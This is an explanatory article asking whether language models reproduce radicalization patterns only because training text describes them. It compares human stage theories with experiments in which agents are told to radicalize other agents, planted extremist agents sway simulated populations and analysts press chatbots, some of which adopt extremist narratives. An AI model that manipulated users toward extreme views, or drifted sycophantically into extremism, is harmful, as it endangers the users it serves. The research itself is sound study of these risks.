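# Whether language models reproduce radicalization patterns only because their training text describes them

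## The claim, and what stage models say about people

A language model is a computer program that produces text, such as the ones behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Radicalization is a process in which beliefs grow more extreme, often with a growing willingness to support or use violence for them. Research on it expanded quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when security officials wanted to know how people turn to terrorism. Several of the theories that followed were stage models, which hold that people radicalize by passing through named steps in a set order. Experiments have shown that a language model's statements can also grow more extreme over a conversation, and the transcript can look much like the steps that stage models describe.

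Suppose a user spends an hour discussing a political grievance with a chatbot. The chatbot first agrees that some group's situation is bad, then calls it unjust, then names the people to blame. By the end, it describes those people as evil and violence against them as justified. These replies follow the stages of radicalization that Randy Borum set out in an FBI bulletin in 2003. *The Radicalization of Homegrown Jihadists* (King and Taylor, 2011), a review of five theories, gives Borum's first three stages as "it's not right", "it's not fair" and "it's your fault". In the fourth, people vilify the group they blame and come to see violence against it as legitimate.

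The transcript fits two explanations. The model may share some piece of human psychology, or it may have recited Borum's bulletin, since the bulletin or some of the many texts that repeat it were probably in the training text.

The second reader holds a version of the contamination explanation, the view that a model shows a psychological pattern because its training text described that pattern or the test for it. The strong form of the claim is that models reproduce radicalization patterns *only* because their training text describes them. Judging it requires knowing something about how models produce text, and more about whether people actually follow the stages.

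### How a language model produces its text

Training comes in two phases. In the first, pretraining, developers use a very large corpus of web pages, books, articles and forum posts to teach the model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The model assigns a probability p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) to every possible next token, and training adjusts billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The process is the same for articles on terrorism as for any other text. If those articles usually move from grievance to blame to violence, a model that has learned to predict them well has also learned that order.

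Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and reward the replies that human raters or other models prefer. This gives the model a default character that is usually helpful, even-tempered and unwilling to endorse violence. The default character is one of many personas the model can write as, because pretraining taught it to continue a sermon, a court transcript or a militant's manifesto in the appropriate voice. Persona drift is movement away from the default character during a conversation.

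A model's internal numbers normally stay fixed during a conversation, but its context changes. The context is all the text the model has available when it writes its next words, including its own earlier replies. A chatbot that sounds moderate in its second reply and militant in its fortieth is the same network with different text in front of it. A new conversation usually starts from the default character again, whereas human militants do not return to their earlier views so easily. This difference does not settle whether similar processes are at work in people and models, but it does mean that whatever changes the model's behavior within a conversation has to act through the context.

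### Three accounts of how people radicalize

The best-known stage model is the staircase that the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam published in 2005. Moghaddam wanted to explain why so few people turn to terrorism when so many live under the same bad conditions. He pictured a narrowing staircase that leads from a ground floor up through five more floors. Everybody starts on the ground floor, where people judge whether their group's situation is fair compared with that of other groups. Those who feel deprived by comparison go up to the first floor and look for ways to improve things. Their next step depends on whether they can rise in society by legitimate means and whether they regard official decisions as fair and open to their influence. Anyone who finds a peaceful route leaves the staircase there.

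On the second floor, people look for a target for their anger and may choose one that did not cause the trouble, which psychologists call displaced aggression. In the jihadist case that Moghaddam mostly had in mind, the target is the West, above all the United States. On the third floor, people, mostly young men in the company of others who think alike, begin to see terrorism as morally justified. On the fourth, they join an organisation, take up a role as fund-raiser, recruiter or bomb-maker, and come to see the world as "us" against "them". On the fifth, a few carry out an attack. Obedience, conformity and psychological distance from the victims help them overcome the ordinary inhibition against killing.

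Moghaddam has called the staircase a metaphor for organising what psychologists know, and King and Taylor read it as a decision tree with an exit at each floor. It is still a stage model, and McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, classify it as one because a person has to cross each floor to reach the next and the order of the floors never varies. They object that the staircase presents the move from the third floor to the fourth as just one more step, when it is a move from radical opinion (thinking terrorism justified) to radical action (joining a terrorist group).

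McCauley and Moskalenko therefore replace the single staircase with two pyramids. At the base of the opinion pyramid are people who do not care about the cause. Above them are sympathizers, who believe in the cause but do not justify violence, then justifiers, who do, and at the top people who feel a personal moral duty to take up violence. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through activists who keep to the law and radicals who break it, to terrorists, whose illegal acts target civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, going up or down. A person's place in one pyramid is also a poor guide to their place in the other. Humam al-Balawi, who killed himself in an attack on a CIA base in Afghanistan, had preached jihad online for months but took no other action until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. Other people have no radical ideas when they join a violent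 group, and join out of love for a friend, to gain status or to escape personal trouble. McCauley and Moskalenko (2026), in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, keep the model and cite questionnaire studies that found activism and radicalism to be separate dimensions.

Arie Kruglanski, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, explains radicalization through need, narrative and network, which give his 3N model its name. In this model, people need to matter and to be respected by those whose opinions they value, and they feel this need most sharply after failure, rejection or humiliation. A narrative, usually an ideology, gives them a way to meet the need and moral reasons why violence is allowed. A network of people who share the narrative rewards those who act on it with the respect they were looking for.

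Bélanger, Moyano and colleagues (2019), in *Radicalization Leading to Violence*, describe need, narrative and network as dynamically interconnected, and treat moving through them in that order as one possible trajectory. They tested that trajectory on 470 Canadians. People who felt more alienated from society expressed more support for political violence, and people who expressed more support for violence were readier to join a radical group. Surveys in Pakistan and Spain showed the same pattern. In an American experiment that manipulated feelings of alienation, moral justification partly explained the link between alienation and support for violence. These studies all measured attitudes, and someone who says on a questionnaire that they would join a group that will "use all means possible" may not actually join one. Ellenberg (2025), in a dissertation that Kruglanski directed, moves the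 theory still further from a sequence by arguing that narrative and network cannot be separated in practice.

Of these three accounts, only Moghaddam's is a stage model. Borum's four statements are another, and so are two theories based on studies of Islamist extremists, one by the sociologist Quintan Wiktorowicz and one by analysts at the New York Police Department (NYPD). Marc Sageman, who studied the social ties of jihadists, instead proposed four factors that interact in no fixed order: moral outrage, a belief that the West is at war with Islam, personal experience that seems to confirm the belief, and contact with a network. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (2026) still uses stages, describing four by which recommendation algorithms and chatbots might lead a user to violence: exposure, reinforcement, group integration and violent action. Each such framework also adds to the text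 on which developers can train later language models.

### How well the stages fit people

The data behind the stage models are thin. King and Taylor found it paradoxical that many theories claim to describe the exact stages when very little evidence exists on the psychology of the people who go through them. Wiktorowicz drew on fieldwork with a single movement, Al-Muhajiroun, based in Britain. NYPD analysts Mitchell Silber and Arvin Bhatt built their 2007 model from five prominent cases in North America and Western Europe, then applied it to three more American cases and two groups of extremists in New York. They reported the same four stages in all of them: pre-radicalization, self-identification with a strict form of Islam, indoctrination and "jihadization".

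Everyone in those samples had already become an extremist. Such samples can show that terrorists had grievances, but to learn whether grievances lead people toward terrorism, researchers also need to study people who had the same grievances and went no further. McCauley and Moskalenko note how rarely anyone has done this. One exception is a 2010 study by Jamie Bartlett, Jonathan Birdwell and Michael King, who compared 58 terrorists with 28 radicals who had never turned to violence. Both groups had felt excluded from society to some degree, distrusted government and hated Western foreign policy, and many in both had experienced an identity crisis. Many people on the lower floors of the staircase were therefore not moving toward violence. The terrorists differed in other ways, including a shallower understanding of Islam and a peer group in which violence brought status.

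Lygre (2009), in *Terrorisme*, a thesis in Norwegian, checked the published evidence for each floor of the staircase and for each move between floors. Most of the component theories had support, including relative deprivation, displaced aggression and conformity, which psychologists had established independently of the staircase. Lygre found no empirical support for the ordered transitions that make the staircase a stage model, and little evidence tying the component processes to terrorism in particular.

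The best evidence for an order comes from Klausen (2016), *A Behavioral Study of the Radicalization Trajectories*. Jytte Klausen, a political scientist at Brandeis University, turned the NYPD's stages into 24 observable behaviours and had coders date the first sign of each in the biographies of 135 American jihadist offenders. No behaviour appeared in every biography, but 14 of the 24 came at the predicted point. Of the 93 offenders who immersed themselves in a group of extremist peers, 90 did so in the predicted stage, and 111 of the 115 who voiced a desire for action first did so in that same stage. Other behaviours could appear at any time. Of the 43 offenders who dropped out of school, only 21 did so in the predicted stage.

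This is a real result, and a reason not to dismiss stage models. But the study had no comparison group of people who stopped early, and the coders worked backwards from court papers and news reports about people whose outcomes they already knew. Planning and committing the crime almost had to come last. Klausen also proposed that later versions of the model move ill-fitting behaviours to whichever stage they most often occurred in. That is sensible for a police tool, but it makes the later versions easier to satisfy. *Radicalization Trajectories* (2020) again used dated biographies to test the NYPD model and identified sequences of behaviour that reliably come before terrorist crime. In *Dynamic, Graph-Based Risk Assessments for the Detection of Violent Extremist Radicalization Trajectories* (2021), Jayasumana and Klausen enlarged the set to 299 American and British jihadists and described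 a "somewhat predictable" pathway. The larger set also included only people with a terrorism conviction, people who had died in an attack and self-declared foreign fighters.

Klausen's explanation for the order of the stages is more relevant to language models than the percentages are. Klausen attributed the order to the Salafi-jihadist belief system, which requires certain changes of habit and dress, and whose preachers and recruiters urge followers to marry within the movement and train with friends. Klausen left open whether white supremacists or anti-government extremists would show a similar pattern. If the explanation is right, some people pass through the stages in order partly because they are following a script. That makes the difference between a person who undergoes a process and a machine that copies a description less clear than the two readers of the transcript supposed.

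In other case histories, the stages occur out of order. Sageman described people who adopted the ideology only after friends or relatives had brought them into a militant group, so a late stage came before an early one. Mohammed Hafez and Creighton Mullins reviewed the field in 2015 and concluded that the case histories do not support an orderly, linear progression.

A much larger recent dataset does not settle the question. Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries, along with 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons. They took twelve factors that earlier research had linked to a willingness to use violence for a cause and tested them together in the same statistical models. Three kept a strong independent association: a readiness to justify violence morally, an obsessive commitment to the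 cause, and a sense that one's group suffers discrimination. The last was weaker and less certain among the prisoners. Bélanger and colleagues match these three factors to Moghaddam's floors, to Borum's stages and to Kruglanski's needs, narratives and networks. Because the finding fits two stage models and also a theory without fixed stages, it gives no reason to prefer one over the others. Each person also answered only once, so the survey cannot show the order in which the factors develop, a limitation Bélanger and colleagues state repeatedly.

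Very few people reach the last stage. McCauley and Moskalenko cite polls in which at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. They estimate that tens of thousands of people hold radical opinions and that perhaps hundreds are jihadist actors, and conclude that 99% of those with radical ideas never act on them. Both estimates are rough, but even a large error would leave very few people at the last stage. Allan Wicker's 1969 review of research on other attitudes had already found that they usually have little or no relation to what people do.

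### What a match to the stages is worth

Imagine that a real person's posts on a forum moved through Borum's four statements in the right order. They would be poor evidence that the person had gone through a psychological process with four stages. How far an observation should move anyone depends on how much likelier it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | staged process) ÷ P(match | no staged process)

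Nobody has measured, for a stage model, how likely a matching order is with the process or without it, but there are reasons to think the two probabilities are fairly close. The probability with the process is below 1, since even Klausen's offenders often departed from the sequence. The probability without it is not small, because the stages are broad and a reader who knows how the story ends can fit a lot of angry writing into them. The order is also partly that of any argument about a wrong. A speaker has to claim that something is unfair before blaming anyone for it, and people writing union leaflets or lawyers' letters follow the same order without radicalizing. If, for illustration, a matching order appeared in 80% of cases with the process and 60% of cases without it, seeing one should raise a reader's confidence that the process is present from 50% to about 57%.

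The ratio is probably worse for a language model, because it can also match the stages by reproducing its training text, without going through the process. A conversation also leaves out most of what the stage models describe. A chatbot without tools cannot join an organisation or carry out an attack, so its transcript can correspond at most to the opinion pyramid, and in people a position on that pyramid predicts action poorly. The offenders Klausen studied took a median of just over four years to go from the first signs to action, and the fastest took four to six months. An hour of chat that matches the same stages in the same order has little else in common with those cases.

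Models and people may still share some process, but resemblance to a stage model is poor evidence for it, and the second reader should be just as careful. A model that produced Borum's stages in order may have learned the order from Borum's work, or the order may follow from the logic of complaint.

### Five explanations

The two readers had one explanation each. There are at least five, and they differ in what the training text would have to contain.

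1. Recall of the theory. The text contained the stage models themselves, in papers, textbooks and encyclopedia articles, and the model reproduces their sequence when a conversation resembles their subject.
2. Imitation of narrated cases. The text contained people becoming extreme, in court records, memoirs, novels and years of forum posts, and the model continues a similar conversation the way such accounts usually continue.
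3. Enactment of a character inferred from text. The conversation implies a certain sort of speaker, and the model writes as that speaker, with traits drawn from everything the text held about people of that sort.
4. General effects of conversation. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to, and the pull of its own earlier replies carry its statements further in whatever direction they began, on any subject.
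5. Processes shared with humans. Training produced something in the model that works as its counterpart works in people, for example a tendency to adjust moral judgments to fit a commitment already made.

A thought experiment can separate these explanations. If developers removed every description and example of a person radicalizing from the corpus and retrained the model from scratch, it could not recall the theory or imitate cases. Those are the two explanations people mean when they attribute the pattern to text that describes it. The effects of conversation would remain, since a model that flatters its users will also flatter angry ones. A process shared with humans would remain too, provided that it had not formed by imitating those accounts. Either would be an independent mechanism, which would produce the pattern even if the training text had never described it.

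The contamination explanation is disputed for cases where a model enacts a character. The stripped corpus would still be full of humiliation, loyalty, revenge and wounded pride, and a model writing as a humiliated and loyal person might produce a justification of violence that no one in the corpus had reached. A defender of the explanation can say that the model is still imitating people, if not radicalization. An opponent can reply that no text described the path and the model assembled it from parts. Much depends on what counts as a description of the pattern. A history of an extremist cell clearly counts, but a novel about a family feud is harder to classify, because it has grievance, blame and killing in the right order without mentioning politics. If imitation requires that the training text contained descriptions or examples of that very pattern, the opponent has the better case. This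 strict requirement also keeps the claim from becoming empty, since nearly everything a model does, including arithmetic, comes from its training in some way.

Several of the five explanations can hold at once. In the invented conversation, sycophancy might move the chatbot towards the user's anger, an inferred character might supply the tone, and partial recall of a textbook might supply the order of the accusations. The word "only" would then be false, even if descriptions in the training text accounted for most of what the psychologist recognised. A tendency to agree with the user could explain why the statements became more extreme, but it would do little to explain why they passed through Borum's headings. Recall of the theory easily accounts for the headings, but a model can know the theory without acting it out, so something else has to explain why the chatbot began to speak as a person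 going through the stages.

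## Experiments that push models toward extreme views

Researchers who study whether a model's statements can become more extreme usually let models talk to each other. This lets them run thousands of conversations at low cost without harming human participants. Each copy of a model, called an agent, has its own instructions and its own record of what has happened so far. The instructions usually give it a persona, such as a 34-year-old secretary in a large city or a firm supporter of subsidies for electric cars. These experiments therefore measure changes in a character the model is playing, and only rarely in its default assistant character.

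### A model that tries to radicalize another

The most direct experiment appears in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, September 2026). It used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for both sides of a conversation. One agent, the target, played a human persona, and the other, the influencer, was told to make the target's beliefs more extreme. The researchers built 3,309 personas from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Each persona copied one respondent's traits, including age, job, income, religion, party and trust in other people, which kept the combinations realistic.

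The influencer first talked with the target until it could name a belief that mattered to the target. The target then picked, from a list of ten trivial beliefs, the one that resonated with it least, for example that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Next, the researchers ran parallel 30-turn conversations. The influencer worked on the important belief in the resonance condition and on the unimportant one in the persuasion condition. Each condition had a matched control in which the influencer discussed the same belief in a neutral tone.

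The important beliefs were fairly tame as well. One was that retirement improves quality of life, and another was that people present an idealized version of themselves online. None of the six examples that Seckin and colleagues print concerns a political or religious cause.

Every five turns, the researchers questioned the target and kept the answers out of the conversation, so that they could not affect what followed. They took six measures:

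- how important the belief was to the target, on a five-point scale;
- the gap between its feelings toward supporters and toward opponents of the belief, each on a scale from 0 to 100;
- how much money it would give to support the belief each month;
- how many hours a week it would spend on the belief;
- whether it would join a protest for the belief that might turn violent;
- whether it would go to war to defend the belief.

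To compare the two conditions, they calculated a difference-in-differences for each measure i:

Δᵢ = (Rᵢᵁ − Rᵢᶜ) − (Pᵢᵁ − Pᵢᶜ)

R stands for resonance and P for persuasion. U marks the conversations in which the influencer could use any approach, and C marks the controls. The first bracket is the influencer's effect on an important belief, beyond the effect of neutral talk about it, and the second is the same effect on an unimportant belief. If influence raised the willingness to go to war by 1.0 points for important beliefs and by 0.4 points for unimportant ones, Δ would be 0.6. A positive Δ means the influencer achieved more with beliefs the target already held.

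Influence raised all six measures above the control, even for trivial beliefs, though for those the effect on violent protest was small and took about ten turns to appear. Δ was positive for every measure from the start and grew as the conversations went on. Seckin and colleagues attribute the early gap to the target's stronger attachment to the important belief. But the formula for Δ should cancel out that attachment, because the controls concerned the same beliefs. The early gap is therefore unexplained unless it arose in the influencer's first few messages.

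The researchers also gave the influencer one of seven tactics from research on human persuasion, including flattery, emotional support, agreement, criticism of opponents and unverified claims. All seven had more effect than neutral talk, but none had the largest effect on every measure. Criticism of opponents produced the greatest commitment of time and the greatest acceptance of violence, but surprisingly little hostility toward opponents. This was because one of the agents had mixed up the belief's supporters and opponents in a few conversations. When the researchers removed those conversations, the unexpected result disappeared.

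Part of the rise may have come from the target copying figures the influencer mentioned in conversation. The influencer's instructions gave it fixed, extreme positions on its feelings toward each side and on how much time and money it would give, while the neutral influencer's positions were moderate or zero. Three of the six measures are based on these quantities, so a target that copied them would have scored as radicalized. This explanation does not apply to the two violence measures, which also rose, because the instructions contained no position on violent protest or war.

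Seckin and colleagues also considered whether the numbers had merely drifted upward or the target was just being agreeable. Before the conversation, each target had named a second belief that followed from the important one. For example, a target that thought satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being also thought meaningful work essential for mental health. When the influencer worked on the important belief, answers about the second belief rose too, while answers about the trivial one stayed low. This is good evidence against a drift that raises all answers alike, but weaker evidence against agreeableness. The two beliefs in a pair are often close to paraphrases of each other, and a text predictor will tend to answer similar questions in similar ways.

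Other checks were more reassuring. The targets gave fairly consistent answers when asked the same questions nine times before the influence began. Seckin and colleagues report that the main results held in two further open models, and their appendix gives the figures for one of them, Qwen3-8B. Some targets dropped the persona and answered that they were an AI without feelings or money. Such answers rose from almost none early on to 6–8% by the end, but leaving them out did not change the overall pattern. Rewording the question about war did change the results, probably because the new wording set off the model's safety training. Seckin and colleagues also warn that "AI agents are not models of humans" and that the results should not be read as findings about people.

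The beliefs were mild, which helps show where the pattern comes from. Court records and memoirs describe people who killed for a nation or a faith, but hardly anyone who went to war over the benefits of retirement. A target that grows readier to fight for such a belief cannot be following a case history about it. It could still be imitating zealots in general, since a model trained on text about many causes can portray a zealot for a new one. General effects of conversation explain more of this result than recall of a stage theory, which explains little. The questionnaire also raised the idea of war itself, so the targets only had to agree.

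### Five extremists among 104 agents

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, studied whole populations instead of pairs. Their framework, EXAM, connects 104 agents in a network, each with about six neighbours. In most runs, five agents at random positions were extremists. They were instructed to always answer at the top or bottom of every scale and to win others over. The other 99 agents had ordinary personas, read whatever reached them through the network, and kept a diary of their beliefs.

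In an election scenario, the agents rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to do six things, such as vote, back an outsider candidate, spread an unverified claim of election fraud or join a movement to dismantle the political establishment. Chen and colleagues measured the drift toward the extremists on each question k:

Δₖ = σₖ (x̄ₖ⁽ᵀ⁾ − x̄ₖʳᵉᶠ)

Here x̄ₖ⁽ᵀ⁾ is the average rating in the final round and x̄ₖʳᵉᶠ is the average before the agents interacted. The sign σₖ is +1 if the extremists always answer 7 and −1 if they always answer 1, so a positive drift is a move toward the extremists' answer. The figures below are averages over the six questions.

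| Model | All agents, after round 1 | All agents, at the end | Ordinary agents only, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +2.854 | +2.782 | +2.716 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +2.841 | +2.894 | +2.834 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +2.885 | +2.861 | +2.798 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.534 | +0.899 | +0.738 |

These are large movements. Before the interaction, the average answers were about 4.1 points from the extremists' answers, so the ordinary agents of the first three models moved roughly two thirds of the way toward the extremists. Those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved well over half of the way after one round, but then moved most of the way back and ended less than a fifth of the way from their starting point to the extremists. Chen and colleagues rule out safety guardrails as the cause because they found no refusals or disclaimers in the transcripts, but they offer no other explanation.

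The figures for all agents include the five extremists, who pull the average up even if nobody listens to them. Their share of Claude's final drift follows from the figure for the 99 ordinary agents:

0.899 − (99/104 × 0.738) ≈ 0.20

The planted agents themselves therefore account for 0.20 of the +0.9, or about 22%. For the other three models, the same 0.20 is about 7% of the total.

It is hard to say how much of the remaining drift the extremists caused. Chen and colleagues compared the final ratings with a survey taken before any interaction, and they did not run the election scenario without extremists. They also used the same starting averages for all four models, so part of the first-round jump may be the difference between those averages and the answers a given model would have given anyway. In a financial crisis scenario run on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the number of extremists made little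 difference. The ordinary agents moved by 2.79 points with one extremist, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten. One extremist may be enough, since every agent it reaches can pass the message on, but the agents may instead have been reacting to the description of the crisis and largely ignoring the extremists.

Chen and colleagues did run a comparison without extremists for one task, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and a player gains by defecting against a partner who cooperates. Agents running on GPT-5.5 cooperated in 95.4% of moves when there were no extremists and in 83.0% when five agents had instructions to defect. Five agents that never cooperate would lower the rate by about 4.6 points on their own, so the ordinary agents account for the rest of the drop. The extremists influenced the ordinary agents but hardly radicalized them.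 In the exchanges that Chen and colleagues print, ordinary agents stopped cooperating with neighbours that kept exploiting them, which is a sensible way to play.

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, November 2026) includes the control that the election scenario lacks. Groups of ten agents discussed subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds. The same agents also took the same surveys without any discussion, each with only the memory of its own earlier answers. Their opinions started with a standard deviation of 0.47 on a scale from −1 to +1. Without discussion, this rose to 0.60 for agents running on GPT-4.1 and fell to 0.14 for agents running on Claude Opus 5. Repeated questioning alone can evidently make a model's answers spread out or converge, so a rise over several rounds is weak evidence of influence unless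 a control rules this out.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues then gave the agents firm personas on opposite sides. Every agent in the five models they tested this way stayed on its side when there was no discussion. The effect of discussion varied by model. GPT-4.1 agents who supported subsidies became more extreme, moving from +0.67 to +0.91. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave up much of their assigned stance, and only 60% of the Claude agents ended on the side where they had started. When the agents started from neutral positions, they did not polarize on any model. The experiment covered only two economic policy questions, with three to five repetitions of each run, so it is unclear whether the models would behave the same way on topics closer to terrorism.

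All of these models almost certainly learned from text that describes radicalization, yet one became more extreme under conditions in which another grew more moderate. Descriptions in the training text are therefore not sufficient to produce the pattern. They could still be necessary, and post-training could determine which models reproduce the pattern.

### The curves and the staircase

Under a stage model such as Moghaddam's staircase, signs of a late stage should stay flat while signs of an early stage rise. Most curves from these experiments do not show this pattern.

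In the resonance condition of Seckin and colleagues, most measures jumped early and then levelled off or even fell, whichever tactic the influencer used. The two violence measures are the most informative. When the influencer's topic was trivial, the target's willingness to go to war over it exceeded the control throughout the conversation. Its willingness to join a protest that might turn violent fell at first in both the influenced and the neutral conversations, and exceeded the control only after about ten turns. On any scale of increasing extremity, willingness to join the protest should have increased before willingness to go to war.

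The curves in the EXAM experiments vary with the scenario. In one about a local epidemic, over 96% of the final drift came in the first round. The ordinary agents started out fairly willing to be vaccinated, at 5.3 on the seven-point scale, and in the standard set-up the population ended at about 2.3, so it went from willing to unwilling in roughly one step. In the election scenario, three models also settled after one round, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose sharply and then fell. Only the financial crisis produced a steady rise over all five rounds. But that curve averages four ratings, including willingness to withdraw savings and to spread rumours, so it does not show whether one of them rose before another.

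Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, ran a longer simulation in which 25 agents, divided into two arbitrary groups, spent three simulated days in a virtual town. They used models from the French company Mistral because popular models such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility. In some runs, they continually added statements to the agents' context saying that the other group threatened their safety or traditions. Hostile acts, such as disrupting a meeting to attack the other group, also peaked early in this simulation and then became less frequent, even though the statements continued.

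In the virtual town, an agent's preference for its own group predicted its later hostile acts, but its hateful language did not. This differs from the usual picture of radicalization, in which hateful talk leads to hostile deeds. The preference also tended to last from one hour to the next. These results give some support to the idea that attitudes come before actions, but not to the idea that radicalization follows a fixed series of steps.

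The mismatch may not mean much. Seckin and colleagues questioned the targets only every five turns, so a target could have passed through several steps in between. The average over thousands of agents would also rise smoothly if each agent made one sudden jump at a different time. To find stages, researchers would have to date each change in each agent separately, as Klausen did with the biographies of jihadists. People often depart from the stages too, so a curve that does not fit them is not evidence that models and people work differently.

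The curves are more useful as evidence about whether models are recalling theories from their training text. A model reciting a stage theory should produce the theory's steps in order, but these experiments show little sign of that. However, this evidence comes only from answers on rating scales, and the agents' own words might follow the theory more closely than their ratings do.

### Stages in the transcripts

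No study appears to have used Moghaddam's staircase, Borum's stages or any other named stage model of radicalization to code the transcripts of language models that became more extreme. This would not be hard to do, since *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) did similar coding when it sorted the answers of 13 language models into Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Nearly all the answers fell into the top two stages.

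Researchers have coded human accounts of radicalization in a similar way. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) uses posts from an online forum where people describe losing a relative or friend to the QAnon conspiracy theory. It sorts the topics of these posts into three phases (before, trigger and after), adapted from a staged model by Borum and from Klausen's work. The topics fit the phases closely, partly because posters had usually told their stories in that order already. A language model could therefore learn the order from such posts without being trained on the theory.

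Studies of extremist text written by models have mostly assessed its severity. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) judges the output of an early model by four characteristics of radicalization. *XGUARD* (2025) is a benchmark that grades single outputs by severity, with vague grievances near the bottom of the scale and support for extremist ideas and propaganda above them. The grades apply to separate pieces of text, so they are not stages that someone must pass through in order.

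The closest thing to a test of chatbots at successive stages of radicalisation is *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism. The researchers tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and several companion apps designed to act as friends. Two analysts played users at one of three stages the researchers had defined: curious about extremist ideas, already convinced of them, or thinking about acting on them. The analysts held 180 conversations of ten prompts each, on antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants, and scored every reply for risk from 1 (none) to 5 (critical).

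The riskiest replies from the nine mainstream chatbots changed across the three phases in a way that resembles radicalization, from belief toward action, but no conversation continued from one phase to the next. Support for conspiracy theories appeared 11 times in the first phase, five times in the second and twice in the third. Vague or permissive remarks about violence appeared nine times, all in the third phase. The chatbots were answering users who asked about different things in each phase, and Dukić and colleagues call the pattern "analytically expected" given how they had designed the prompts. The average risk barely differed between the phases, at 1.8, 1.6 and 1.7.

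The average risk score rose from 1.6 at the first turn of a conversation to 2.1 at the tenth, excluding Arya, the chatbot of the fringe platform Gab, which scored about 4.2 throughout. Claude's score did not change, while the score of Nomi, a companion app, rose by 1.5 points. In some conversations, Nomi adopted extremist narratives that it had rejected at the start. However, the analysts contributed to the increase because they were free to press harder wherever a chatbot showed weakness. The scores also measure how dangerous a reply might be for the user, not how extreme the chatbot's stated views are. None of the chatbots encouraged violence, and they almost always argued against it.

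The same caution applies to the hypothetical chatbot that seemed to pass through Borum's stages in an hour. If its user went from grievance to blame to hatred, a chatbot that only mirrored the user would have followed Borum's order because the user's messages did.

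## How descriptions in training text could become behaviour

For the contamination explanation to hold, the training text must contain descriptions of radicalization, and the model must learn how they usually unfold. A conversation must then resemble the opening of such a description closely enough for the model to draw on it, and the model must write the next step of the pattern in the first person. Merely mirroring the user takes fewer steps and doesn't require any descriptions of radicalization in the training text.

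The last condition is easy to overlook, because a model can learn the theory without acting it out. When a user moves from describing a grievance to blaming someone for it, a model that has learned Borum's four statements might call the culprit evil, but it might equally point out that extremists often come to justify violence this way.

### Theories, stories and extremist speech

Theories of radicalization describe the steps and their order in abstract terms. Narrated cases also give an order, along with people, motives and an ending. Extremist speech, such as a manifesto or a hateful post, usually contains no such sequence, because its writer is already convinced. A model can learn from it how extremists name enemies and argue for violence.

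Only extremist speech has a published estimate. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, looked for it in Dolma, an open corpus of about 3 trillion tokens compiled for the OLMo family of models. They drew 200,000 documents at random and had four language models judge whether each one was extremist. They did this under three definitions:

- The British government's definition covers the promotion of ideologies of violence, hatred or intolerance that aim to destroy other people's rights or overturn liberal democracy.
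- J.M. Berger's covers the belief that one's own group cannot succeed or survive without hostile action against another.
- Alex Schmid's lists traits such as intolerance, authoritarianism and a preference for violence over persuasion.

A further model, GPT-4o mini, rechecked every text that the others had flagged. Under the British definition, the strictest of the four models, Gemma 4, flagged 195 texts, and GPT-4o mini confirmed 150 of them:

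150 ÷ 200,000 = 0.00075 = 0.075%

That is about one document in 1,300. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read ten confirmed texts for each definition. Only five of the ten in the British set were extremist. The others included a news article, a text that argued against extremism and two heated political pieces without extremist narratives. If the same share holds for all 150, about 75 are extremist, or 0.0375% of the sample. But with only ten texts read, the result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about a fifth to four fifths, or between 28 and 122 of the 150.

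Across all three definitions, Mattheis classed ten of the 30 texts as extremist and six more as hate speech. From this, Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that the sample contains roughly 100 such documents, or one in 2,000. They call this a lower bound because they could not check how many extremist texts the models had missed. The 0.075% is not a lower bound in this sense, since it includes false alarms. Dolma has about 5 billion documents apart from computer code, so at one in 2,000 it would contain 2.5 million such documents, or 250,000 if the estimate were ten times too high. Much of Dolma comes from web collections that other developers also use, so most general-purpose models have probably trained on some of this material.

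Of the ten extremist texts among the 30, nine were right-wing and one was left-wing. None contained jihadist narratives, possibly because online platforms remove such material more strictly, Nikolaev and Mattheis think. The best-known stage models of radicalization rest largely on jihadist cases. If Dolma is typical, a language model that reproduces a jihadist sequence more likely learned it from journalists, courts and scholars than from jihadists. The left-wing text was a long, detailed account of radicalization, so a search for extremist speech also finds some accounts of this kind.

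Language models have plausibly been trained on a great deal of radicalization theory, but nobody appears to have counted the texts about stage theories in a pretraining corpus. Researchers could search Dolma, an open corpus, for Moghaddam's staircase or Borum's four statements.

### What a narrated case looks like

The QAnon posts in *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* are a good example of how ordinary people tell stories about radicalization. The study began with 31,837 posts from a Reddit support forum and kept the 12,747 in which the writer describes someone close to them. It is not known whether any of these posts were in a particular model's training data.

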